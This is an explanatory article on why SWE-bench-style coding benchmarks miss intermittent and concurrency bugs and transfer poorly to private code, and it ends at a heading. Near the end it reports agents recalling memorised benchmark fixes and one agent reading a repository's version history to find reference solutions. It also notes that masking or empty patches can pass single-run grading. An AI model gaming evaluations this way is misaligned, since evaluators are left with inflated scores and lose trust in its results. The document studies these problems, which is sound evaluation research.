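# Why public coding benchmarks miss rare and intermittent failures in private software

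## Coding benchmarks, intermittent bugs and private code: the basic terms

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools such as a file editor and a command line. Companies use these agents to fix bugs, and often compare them by their scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatically graded answers. One of the best known is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), built from 2,294 problems that had come up in 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, and that subset became a common way to compare agents.

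A company's own software can contain bugs that appear only on some runs, in code that no benchmark builder has seen. How much a benchmark score reveals about such bugs depends on what the benchmark's tasks consist of.

### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

The task django-11099 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Grosse reported on the project's public bug tracker, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django compares each new name with a pattern of permitted characters. The pattern ended in `$`, which normally marks the end of the text but in Python also matches just before a final line break. Grosse proposed replacing it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text, and called the change trivial.

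Each SWE-bench task is a record containing the text of a bug report (the "issue"), the exact version of the project's files before the bug was fixed (the "repository"), the developers' own fix (the "reference patch"), and two lists of tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks the result. The agent receives the issue and the repository and must produce a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. As OpenAI explains, the agent does not see the tests that will be used to mark its work.

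The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, sets its limits and collects its patch. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) calls this the "scaffold", while *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses "evaluation harness" for the whole system that invokes the agent, runs the tests and produces the score.

*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises how two agents handled the Django task. Both found the right file and changed the same two lines. One wrote two test scripts that crashed because Django's settings were missing, then a third that checked the new pattern in isolation. It submitted its patch without running any of Django's existing tests. The other compared the old pattern with the new one, saw the old one accept a bad name, and ran all 494 tests for Django's login and account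 code.

Marking happens afterwards and ignores all of this. The benchmark's software applies the patch to a copy of the repository and runs the two lists of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the code before the reference fix and pass after it. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of Django's current tests, has a suitable example: it feeds the username check a name ending in a line break and expects an error. The old code raises no error, so the test fails. The repaired code raises one.
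- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, and guard against damage elsewhere. A check that Django still refuses a seven-character password would serve. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 such additional tests per task.

The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. Leaderboards report the resolve rate, which is the percentage of tasks resolved. The best model in the 2023 paper resolved 1.96 percent, and later agents have scored far higher. Each resolved task in the 500-task Verified set adds 0.2 percentage points to the score, regardless of how long the bug takes to fix or how much harm it did. OpenAI's annotators judged that 196 of these tasks would take a developer less than fifteen minutes and that 45 would take more than an hour.

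An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour is correct. In SWE-bench, the tests are the oracle. (Jimenez and colleagues use the word differently, for a setting in which the model receives the files that the reference patch edits.) Tests check the code's behaviour rather than its wording, which is mostly an advantage. For example, both agents above also replaced the symbol at the start of the pattern, as Grosse had suggested. Django's developers kept that symbol after confirming that the two versions behave identically there, and it is still in Django's published source code. A line-by-line comparison with the reference patch would mark both agents wrong, but a test of which names the pattern accepts gives the same result for either version.

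Tests can also be a poor oracle. OpenAI describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, whose hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in one exact wording. The issue text doesn't mention a warning, and the developers agreed on the wording in a discussion that the agent cannot read.

One run of each test is enough in this example, because the old pattern always accepts the bad username and the new one always rejects it, on any machine and at any time.

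### A bug that fails only sometimes

An intermittent bug is a software fault that causes failure on some runs but not others, depending on conditions the tester does not fully control. A typical example involves threads, which are parts of one program that run at the same time and share data.

Suppose an account holds 100 euros. Thread A deposits 50 and thread B deposits 30, so the balance should end at 180. Each thread reads the balance, adds its amount, and writes the sum back.

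| Step | Order that works | Stored balance | Order that fails | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 100 | 100 | A reads 100 | 100 |
| 2 | A writes 150 | 150 | B reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | B reads 150 | 150 | A writes 150 | 150 |
| 4 | B writes 180 | 180 | B writes 130 | 130 |

In the failing order, B uses an outdated balance, and its write erases A's deposit. Programmers call this a lost update. No line of the code is wrong on its own, and no error message appears.

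The two reads and two writes can interleave in six ways. Only two give the correct balance of 180, the ones where one deposit finishes before the other starts. The other four all lose a deposit. Failure can still be rare, because the six orders are far from equally probable. Suppose each deposit takes one microsecond from read to write, and the two arrive at independent random moments within the same second. They collide only if they start less than a microsecond apart, which has a chance of about two in a million. This is the failure probability, p, which is the chance that one run of a given test or operation fails. A developer who tries the pair of deposits a thousand times will almost certainly see only correct balances, but a bank that handles a million such pairs a day should expect about two wrong balances daily.

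The programmer does not choose the order. The operating system's scheduler decides which thread runs when. Arpaci-Dusseau, in *Concurrency*, a textbook chapter, notes that a new thread may start at once or may have to wait, "depending on the whims of the scheduler". IIT Madras' *Operating systems*, a set of lecture slides, has a program in which two threads should together raise a counter to 20,000,000. One run ended at 19,345,221 and another at 19,221,041, from the same code. Those threads do nothing except update the counter, so they collide constantly. The bank's deposits are spread out and seldom do. Heavy traffic would bring them closer together, and a condition of that sort, which lets a dormant fault cause a failure, is called a trigger. (Reliability researchers call a fault like this a Mandelbug, and one like the username fault a Bohrbug.)

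The proper repair is a lock, which makes the second thread wait until the first has written its result. With a lock, the four bad orders cannot occur and p for this fault drops to zero. A patch that only halves the time between read and write lowers p to one in a million but leaves the fault in place. A test that runs the two deposits once would almost certainly pass on the original code and on both patched versions.

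### Flaky tests

A flaky test both passes and fails on the same version of the code. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) defines a test as flaky if it passes at least once, but not every time, in n runs under the same conditions. Crashes and timeouts count as failures. In *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), a study of software's power use, the test suite of one version of a project called Maker failed in 5 of 30 runs.

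A flaky test can be a symptom of an intermittent bug, but either can occur without the other. *On the use of test smells for prediction of flaky tests* (2021) reproduces a test with a two-second limit. If a resource the test needs is slow to become ready, the test fails, even though the product may be sound. Conversely, a program can contain a lost-update bug for years without any flaky tests, because no test makes two deposits at once. The formal definition of a flaky test also depends on n, the number of runs. A test that fails with a probability of one in a thousand will usually pass all ten of ten runs, giving no reason to call it flaky.

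### Three things that go by the name "intermittent"

In research on coding agents, words like "intermittent", "flaky" and "unreliable" refer to three separate problems, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

An agent may have to repair an existing intermittent bug. For example, someone at a bank reports that balances are occasionally short, and the agent must work out that two threads are interfering with each other and add a lock. Much of the difficulty is in reproducing the failure.

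An agent may also introduce an intermittent bug while working on an unrelated task. For example, when asked to make deposits faster, it might remove a lock whose purpose is not obvious, or add a second way to change the balance without using the lock. Even if the original task is repeatable and its tests pass every time, the new bug can still reach customers.

The agent itself can also vary between runs. It may solve a task once and fail the identical task the next time, even when the bug occurs every time. For example, the task django-11049 concerns an error message that describes the wrong format for durations. In *$V_1$* (2026), the model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for it. At least one corrected the message, while another added a help text elsewhere and left the wrong message unchanged.

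This variation is the best measured of the three. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on all 500 Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The resolve rate of an unchanged configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not make the results repeatable.

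They also report two figures that separate what an agent can do from what it does dependably. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. Take a task that an agent solved in 5 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to pick 5 runs out of 10, and just one of them contains only successes, so the task contributes 1/252 to pass^5. It contributes 251/252 to pass@5, since only one selection contains no success. Averaged over all tasks, the results for two agents were:

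| Agent | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym harness | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 with the nano-agent harness | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

The stronger agent was also more consistent, so these results don't establish how large the gaps are for today's best models. But other benchmarks also show inconsistent results across repeated runs. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model through 32 test scenarios five times each. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times as high when a task counted as solved after one success in three attempts as when all three had to succeed.

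None of these numbers measures lost updates. To tell the three problems apart, an evaluator has to repeat different steps. Running a test many times on the original code can expose the intermittent bug the agent was given. Running it many times on one patched version can expose a fault the agent left in or added. Running the agent afresh many times and marking each patch measures the agent's own variation, though any flaky tests add some noise. A benchmark that runs the agent once and its tests once measures none of the three. Steady scores can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that an oracle may give the same mark to quite different attempts, in which case the repeats show only that the marking is stable.

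### What makes code private

The repair of django-11099 is public in several places. The bug report contains a working correction, Django's website shows the repaired lines, Debian redistributes the tests, and the benchmark's record includes the reference patch. Language models are trained on text like this. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably already included SWE-bench tasks. When training data contains tasks or their solutions, which is called contamination, a model may produce a correct patch partly from memory.

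Code that a company writes for itself is usually absent from a model's training data, as are the bug reports and discussions about it. For example, a bank's payment code sits on the bank's own servers, so it is not in the public text used to train models. The separation between private code and training data is not complete, because private systems contain a good deal of open-source software and a company can agree to let a model developer train on its code.

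Private code also has its own tools and vocabulary. An engineer might write that "the Friday sweep double-posts when Heron fails over", where Heron is an in-house message system and the sweep is a weekly transfer between ledgers. An agent working inside the company can open Heron's source files, but it lacks the background of manuals, forum answers and example projects that it has for Django. Some of what it needs may be undocumented and known only to a few employees.

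Outsiders also cannot inspect private code. Anyone can download SWE-bench, read the tests and dispute them. OpenAI's 93 developers did this for 1,699 of its tasks and rejected 68.3 percent of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. When a company reports how an agent did on its private code, readers cannot check in the same way whether the tasks were clear or the tests fair.

### Two separate gaps

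A benchmark like SWE-bench tests repeatable failures in public code, while the bank is worried about intermittent failures in private code. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of task.

| | Repeatable failure | Intermittent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | Django accepts a username ending in a line break | An open-source database occasionally loses an update |
| Private code | A company's invoices always round one tax rate wrongly | The bank's ledger loses two deposits in a million |

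Suppose the bank builds a benchmark from its own repositories in the SWE-bench format. This largely removes contamination and requires the agent to work with Heron. The bank can easily include the rounding error, but it still can't include the lost deposit, because the format requires a test that fails before the fix, and an ordinary test of two deposits passes nearly every time even with the bug present.

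Suppose instead that researchers collect lost-update bugs from open-source databases and find a way to force the operations into the order that causes the failure, so that each bug can be reproduced on demand. Their benchmark would measure whether agents can reason about timing, but on code whose fixes may be in the training data and with widely documented tools. A good score would not show how well the same agent would handle the bank's ledger.

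Measuring the two losses separately and adding them up could also be misleading. Tracking down an intermittent failure depends heavily on using logs, traffic and restarts of neighbouring services to work out what the system was doing at the time. In private software, that requires internal tools, so an unfamiliar environment could hurt an agent's performance more on the lost deposit than on the rounding error. Measuring that effect directly would require tasks that combine private code with intermittent failures.

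## How benchmark construction leaves out intermittent bugs

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use past repairs by open-source developers as tasks, keeping only those a program can grade. A repair becomes a task only if it has a public issue, a merged fix (one the project accepted into its code), a test that came with the fix, a container in which the project runs, and a test result that changes from fail to pass. Newer benchmarks add a stability check.

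Two papers report how many candidates pass selection. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez and colleagues) started with pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 Python projects. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) automated the process and ended with tasks from 3,971 projects in 11 programming languages.

| What remains | SWE-bench | SWE-Bench++ |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 93,139 | not reported |
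| Merged, linked to an issue, with changes to test files | 11,407 | 137,048 |
| Project builds and software can read its test results | not reported | 28,513 |
| Final tasks | 2,294 | 11,133 |

These counts do not separate intermittent bugs from other rejects, so their losses at each step have to be worked out from the rules.

### From a bug report to a merged fix

A bug becomes a benchmark task only if someone reports it publicly and a developer fixes it. Both are less likely for an intermittent failure. A user who sees it once may retry and move on, and a developer who cannot reproduce it has little information for diagnosing it and may close the report without a fix.

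SWE-bench also leaves out fixes for bugs that nobody reported. Its software links a pull request to an issue by searching the pull request for phrases such as "fixes #24". If a developer notices a missing lock while reading the code and adds it without filing an issue, the search finds no match.

The choice of projects also affects how many intermittent bugs a benchmark contains. SWE-bench includes Matplotlib, which draws charts, and SymPy, which does algebra. Programs like these mostly compute an answer and stop, so their threads have fewer chances to interfere with each other than those of a database. Timing bugs are uncommon even among reports for software that runs across many servers. *DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 60 bugs from 13 such systems, describes bugs that require reasoning across processes or about the order of events as a small fraction of any project's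 issue tracker. A low number of timing bugs in SWE-bench would therefore not prove that the later filters had removed many.

Some benchmarks explicitly require bugs to be repeatable. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) has 200 tasks from open-source web applications, all with bugs that are "reproducible through normal use". Its builders reproduced every bug by hand in a browser, so a button that fails once in a thousand clicks would not qualify.

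### Fixes without a test

SWE-bench requires the pull request to change a file with a word like "test" in its path. The bank's bug can be fixed with a lock, which takes a few lines, but a useful test is much harder to write because it has to make two deposits collide within a microsecond. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programming problems, states that unit tests cannot systematically explore the orders in which threads may run. A developer could reasonably merge the lock after a colleague's review without adding a test, and SWE-bench would then exclude the bug.

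Nobody knows how many repairs SWE-bench lost this way. Jimenez and colleagues give only a combined count of 81,732 pull requests removed because they weren't merged, weren't linked to an issue, or didn't change tests. When they collected 19,000 examples for training a model, they dropped the test condition and noted that this gave them a much larger set. The condition evidently excludes many ordinary bugs as well.

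A careful developer can write a test that forces the threads to run in the order that triggers the bug. The test might pause thread A just after it reads the balance, let thread B complete its deposit, and then let A continue. This test fails every time on the old code, so the bug becomes repeatable. But the pause may need a hook, a named point in the deposit code where a test can stop it. If the developer adds the hook in the same change as the lock, the old code lacks the hook and the test crashes on a missing name. SWE-bench discards tasks with this kind of crash because an agent could not be expected to guess the name.

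In SWE-Bench++, if the old code fails to build with the new tests in place, Wang and colleagues classify the task as a feature request and accept new tests that pass after the change. The lost deposit bug could enter the benchmark this way, but nobody would have seen the bug make its test fail.

SWE-bench may well contain some timing bugs, but they would mostly be ones whose failures developers had already made repeatable, using functions that existed before the fix.

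### A container in which the project runs

A container packages a project's code with the tools and libraries it needs, so a benchmark can run the same task on any suitable machine. Old code is difficult to build inside one, and most of the losses in SWE-Bench++ occur at this step, where 108,535 of the 137,048 candidates failed either to build or to produce test results that the software could read.

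About 41 percent of Python and Go candidates got through, compared with 19 percent for Rust and roughly 10 percent for C and C++, so some databases and other heavily threaded systems were probably left out. Of the 60 bugs in DDBench, 23 are in C++ projects and 25 are in Go projects. Since Go candidates got through as often as Python ones, language explains only part of the problem.

Software also runs under different conditions in a container. The bank runs its software on several servers under heavy traffic, while the container runs a few tests on one machine with no other traffic. Two deposits collide much less often in the container, and a bug that requires one server to lose contact with another cannot occur with only one server. Yan and colleagues conclude that the standard format excludes bugs that need several machines, unpredictable scheduling, or a record of the running system's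 state to reproduce.

### One run before the fix and one after

Once the container works, SWE-bench's software adds the developers' tests to the old code and runs them once. It then applies the reference patch and runs them once more. At least one test must go from fail to pass. Jimenez and colleagues report that failures to install, apply or run generally remove about half of the candidates. The rest of the removed tasks have no fail-to-pass test or have the missing-name crashes described above.

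Suppose the fix for an intermittent bug did ship with a test, and that the test fails with probability p on the buggy code and never on the fixed code. The single run before the fix then has probability p of recording a failure. At p = 0.01, about 99 out of 100 such tests pass both before and after the fix, so those bugs yield no task. The bank's bug, at two in a million, would almost never yield one.

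In benchmark records, intermittent bugs look the same as tasks with an irrelevant or broken test. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) re-ran tests from existing task collections and excluded 3,238 tasks. In 1,652 of them, the reference patch did not make the designated tests pass. Another 391 had no usable fail-to-pass test, including some whose tests already passed on the buggy code. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) started with 293 published Java tasks and kept 250, after removing those without fail-to-pass behaviour and allowing for two that appeared in both source benchmarks. Some of the rejected tests passed on both versions of the code. Intermittent failure could explain such results, but so could a changed environment or a badly chosen test, and neither paper separates these causes.

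The same condition applies to artificial bugs. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) train a model to insert bugs into working projects and count a bug as valid only if at least one previously passing test now fails.

Running tests only once on each version can also create a false label. A flaky test that is unrelated to the bug and fails 10 percent of the time on either version has a 9 percent chance (0.1 × 0.9) of failing before the fix and passing after it. The benchmark would then treat it as a test of the repair. *REAP* (2026), which describes a benchmark built at Meta, gives this risk as a reason for running tests several times.

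Most labels may rest on a single usable test run. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which compares test results with developers' decisions to accept code, found 996 fail-to-pass results. Of these, 847 had only one usable run, 41 had support from repeated runs, and 108 had conflicting evidence. Conflicts outnumber confirmations by more than two to one, although results with more than one run may not be typical of the rest.

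### What the stability checks repeat

Benchmark builders use repeated runs to find unstable tests, but they do not all repeat the same thing.

Wang and colleagues build each SWE-Bench++ environment three times and require it to start every time. They then run the reference solution against the tests three times, in separate containers, and keep the task only if all the results are identical. These repeated runs use the fixed code, and the evidence that the buggy code fails comes from one logged run.

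In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) test agents on long sequences of connected changes, which they call milestones. They run each milestone's test suite three times and exclude any test whose results differ, which removed between 0 and 16 tests per project. In describing this check, they do not specify whether the three runs use the code from before or after the change. The penalty is milder than in SWE-Bench++ because they remove only the unstable test, and the milestone still counts towards the score if it has another test that starts passing with the change.

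For DDBench, Yan and colleagues run the bug-triggering steps k times on the buggy code and admit a case only if it fails every time. They drop any case that is still unstable after five rounds of improvement. They report that a script seldom passes their checks on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Buggy code | Fixed code | What an unstable result removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | one run | one run | no repeat check |
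| SWE-Bench++ | one run | three runs, identical results | the whole task |
| SWE-Milestone | three runs per milestone, version not specified | see left | the individual test |
| DDBench | k runs, all must fail | must pass | the whole case, after five rounds |

### The survival arithmetic

If a test fails with probability p on the buggy code, and the runs are independent, it fails three times in a row with probability p³ and passes three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. The three results are mixed with probability 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³.

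| p on the buggy code | Fails in one run | Fails in all three | Passes all three | Results disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 1/6 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 57.9% | 41.7% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.000002 | 0.0002% | almost 0% | 99.9994% | 0.0006% |

The row for one in six matches a real case. In *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories*, one version of the Maker project passed the initial check, but its test suite later failed in 5 of 30 runs. If its true failure rate is one in six, three runs would all pass more often than not.

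The table shows two ways a bug can drop out of a benchmark. At p = 0.5, three runs on the buggy code will probably disagree, and the builders will discard the test as flaky. At p = 0.01, all three will probably pass, so the builders will take it for a stable test that doesn't detect the bug. The count of flaky tests therefore omits the rarest bugs, which are also the hardest to catch before release.

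It also matters which version of the code the builders test repeatedly. A good reference fix makes the test pass every time, so the three SWE-Bench++ runs on the fixed code agree and the stability check removes nothing. The buggy code is run only once, and the bug is admitted only if the test fails on that run, which happens with probability p. Requiring three failures on the buggy code would lower that probability to p³. For p = 0.5, the benchmark would then admit one bug in eight instead of one in two.

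Real runs are not fully independent. Three runs in a row on an idle machine share the same conditions, so they tend to agree more often than the formula predicts, and a few repeats will detect even fewer intermittent bugs.

Researchers looking for flaky tests use far more runs than benchmark builders do. According to *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), an earlier project, FlakeFlagger, ran each test suite 10,000 times. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a study at Uber, ran each flaky test 1,000 times to capture a failure, with randomness added to the scheduling. Benchmark builders can hardly do this for every candidate, since SWE-Bench++ already takes about 67 minutes per task, mostly for building and testing.

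### Grading with one run

An intermittent bug can still get into a benchmark by luck. If 1,000 bugs with p = 0.01 each have a test, and each test is run once before the fix, about ten of the bugs would get in.

Those ten would make poor tasks. SWE-bench runs the tests once on the agent's patch, so a patch that changes nothing passes with probability 1 − p, which here is 99 percent, while a correct patch always passes. An agent could get nearly full credit just by adding a comment. Even at p = 0.5, a useless patch would pass half the time.

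A masking patch, which hides the failure without fixing its cause, can pass in the same way. If it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.05, it passes a single run 95 percent of the time.

### The case for filtering

The designers' main argument for excluding flaky tests is fairness. Deng and colleagues write that these tests make an evaluation much less reliable, because an agent can lose credit over a failure that its patch did not cause.

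The chance that a random test failure will cause a correct patch to fail grows quickly with the number of tests. A typical SWE-bench task has 51 tests that must keep passing. If each failed at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch would fail the task about 5 percent of the time. SWE-Milestone has an average of 6,218 such tests per milestone. If each failed at random once in 100,000 runs, a correct patch would fail about 6 percent of the time. At one failure in 10,000 runs, it would fail about 46 percent of the time, which is too often for the scores to be useful for comparing agents.

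This is a good reason to keep unstable tests out of the grading of unrelated work and, if the benchmark runs each test only once, to reject a task whose only test is unstable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule keeps every released oracle reliable but admits fewer cases.

When a benchmark filters out unstable tests, it also removes the bugs those tests would catch, so its resolve rate measures only how well agents fix repeatable failures. A company that uses that rate to judge whether an agent can fix an intermittent bug, such as one that occasionally loses deposits, is assuming that agents good at fixing one kind of bug are also good at fixing the other. Benchmark builders can sometimes include intermittent bugs and still grade fairly, by forcing the failure to occur or by grading over many runs.

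Filtering can also remove evidence of a real fault. Deng and colleagues list race conditions, in which the result depends on which thread acts first, among the common causes of flaky tests, along with random data and outside services. When a test gives different results across three runs, those runs cannot show whether the race is in the test or in the product, and the filter removes the test either way.

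### Noise that remains after filtering

A task that passes stability checks may still be unstable on other machines. The best evidence comes from benchmarks that ask agents to make code faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) re-ran the reference patches for all 740 tasks in three of these benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They ran three rounds on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 replays per task.

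All three benchmarks had rules to exclude weak or noisy tasks. GSO generally requires each selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast after the reference patch. SWE-Perf times each test 20 times, removes outliers and requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5 percent. SWE-fficiency requires the average time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the running time after the patch. Chen and colleagues reapplied these rules.

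| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 replays | Valid under its own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Median variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% | 3.81 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.41 points |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% | 2.41 points |

Only six tasks could not be evaluated, for reasons such as missing software or data. SWE-Perf did worst even though its timings varied least. Its typical reference patch barely changed the running time, so small fluctuations could hide or reverse the measured gain. Chen and colleagues suggest that its tests, which came from the projects' ordinary unit tests, may not run the improved code heavily enough.

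Passing all 12 replays is a demanding standard, since a task that met its rule 95 percent of the time, independently in each replay, would pass all 12 only 54 percent of the time. The replays also mix random noise with real differences between processors. And running time is a continuous quantity, whereas Chen and colleagues describe the pass-or-fail results of benchmarks like SWE-bench as "usually reproducible", so their percentages do not carry over to bug-fixing tasks. For those tasks too, however, a check on one set of machines can miss instability that appears on another.

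Some bug-fixing tasks also remain unstable. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) measured the speed of patches, which requires repeatable tests, and removed 87 tasks that lacked them. Some of these tasks did not pass their tests consistently even when run in the original way, because outside services were unreachable or the dataset had faults. Others failed only under the study's stricter conditions, for instance because a test relied on an earlier test in the same file. The 87 are therefore not a count of intermittent bugs.

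### No published count of timing bugs

No one appears to have published a count of concurrency or timing bugs in SWE-bench or the benchmarks modelled on it, and the categories in use do not separate them. Jimenez and colleagues sorted 2,289 labels from their issues into bugs (442), features (167), regressions (39) and other (1,641). Wang and colleagues examined 488 SWE-Bench++ tasks by hand and found 298 bug fixes, 150 new features, 22 code reorganisations, 12 performance improvements and a few others. Either set could include timing bugs, classified only as bugs.

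*Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by how widely each change was spread, how much code it added, and how central the affected code was. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures, and several differences matched the builders' rules for selecting tasks. This supports the general idea that selection rules shape what a benchmark contains, but none of the measures concerns timing.

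Counts exist for some collections that deliberately include such bugs. In DDBench, 11 of the 60 cases (18.3 percent) are data races, deadlocks and similar hazards. *HWE-Bench* (2026), which applies the SWE-bench approach to 417 bugs in hardware designs, has a separate category for timing and synchronisation. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of bug collections, lists several devoted to concurrency, including RaceBench and RADBench for C and C++ and JaConTeBe for Java. These collections can't establish the rate in SWE-bench, because their builders chose projects and bugs differently. To find that rate, someone would have to read SWE-bench's reference patches and issue discussions and classify each bug by cause.

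## How far public scores carry over to private code

An agent that resolves 80 percent of a public benchmark's tasks may resolve a much smaller share of similar tasks in a company's own code, for three reasons. The model may have seen the public solutions during training, and memorising them raises only the public score. The benchmark's tests may mark some patches wrongly, which can make the score too high or too low even on public code. The company's code may also differ, with unfamiliar names, thinner documentation or larger changes. Such differences usually lower the private score, although unusually simple code could raise it.

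Nearly all the evidence on how well public scores carry over to private code comes from repeatable bugs. This evidence is relevant to the gap between public and private code, but it doesn't show how agents handle intermittent failures in either.

### Memorised solutions

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026. For every task in the Verified set, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's number, description, reference patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to vary its wording and draw out details. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

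One of those cases is django-11099, the username bug. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's number and produced the substance of the bug report and the reference patch, including the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, along with a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django login fix from a fragment of its description.

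OpenAI found recall of this kind in every model it tested but did not report how many tasks were affected. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough count. Reviewers split each issue into small pieces, revealed them one at a time to a model that could not see the repository, and judged after each piece whether the model had produced task-specific details it had not been shown. Every model gave clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks and produced parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18 percent. The 65 percent figure is weaker evidence because it appears to include answers that only named the right file, which a model that knows Django well could sometimes infer from the description.

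An agent may be able to recall a fix on request without relying on memory when it works on the task. GPT-5.2's work on django-14725 is stronger evidence of such reliance. The tests for that task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning while solving it included a note that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Some of this is ordinary expertise, since a developer who follows Django's release notes would also know about `edit_only`, but release notes for Heron, the bank's in-house message system, are not in any model's training data.

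A solution can also leak during the test itself. The containers for SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI, held each project's full version history, including the later commit with the fix. Morph, a company that sells coding models, cites a March 2026 bug report describing a run of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 of these tasks with the mini-swe-agent harness. In 21 percent of them, the agent used the history to find the reference solution. An open bug at a company has no future fix to find, so these successes cannot carry over.

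### Tests that reject correct patches

In the same publication, OpenAI audited the grading of SWE-bench Verified. It took 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, which is 82 of them:

- In 49 tasks (35.5 percent), the tests demand a particular implementation. The tests for pylint-4551 import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that fixes the bug under any other name fails.
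- In 26 tasks (18.8 percent), the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. The developers' change behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues. The task describes one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 7 tasks (5.1 percent) have other faults.

The figure of 59.4 percent covers only the 138 audited tasks. The auditors examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, and impossible tasks are bound to be among those, so faults were most likely there. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4 percent of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the error rate of 5 to 10 percent that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as an earlier estimate.

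If no agent could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. Yet Morph lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0 percent, which leaves 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It could have guessed correctly, used hints in the surrounding code, or memorized the answers, and the score alone doesn't show which.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the public tasks) as broken. A separate review of the flagged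 tasks by five engineers found 249 (34.1 percent) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent are broken overall. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

Three of the four kinds of fault in this audit can cause correct work to fail: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit what the tests require, and descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The team that built Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found an example in SWE-Bench Pro while collecting hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks. In one task, the tests check for log messages in a format that the instructions never specify.

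To keep tests from rejecting valid solutions, people added a list of requirements to each task in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) and, where necessary, the exact names of the functions that the tests would call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. The paper attributes the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, though some of it may come from agents that misjudged what the developers wanted.

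Neither version of the score matches the bank's situation. The full description gives an agent more help than it would get at work, because an engineer's ticket rarely lists function names and detailed requirements. With only the short description, the tests reject solutions over harmless differences that a colleague would accept.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

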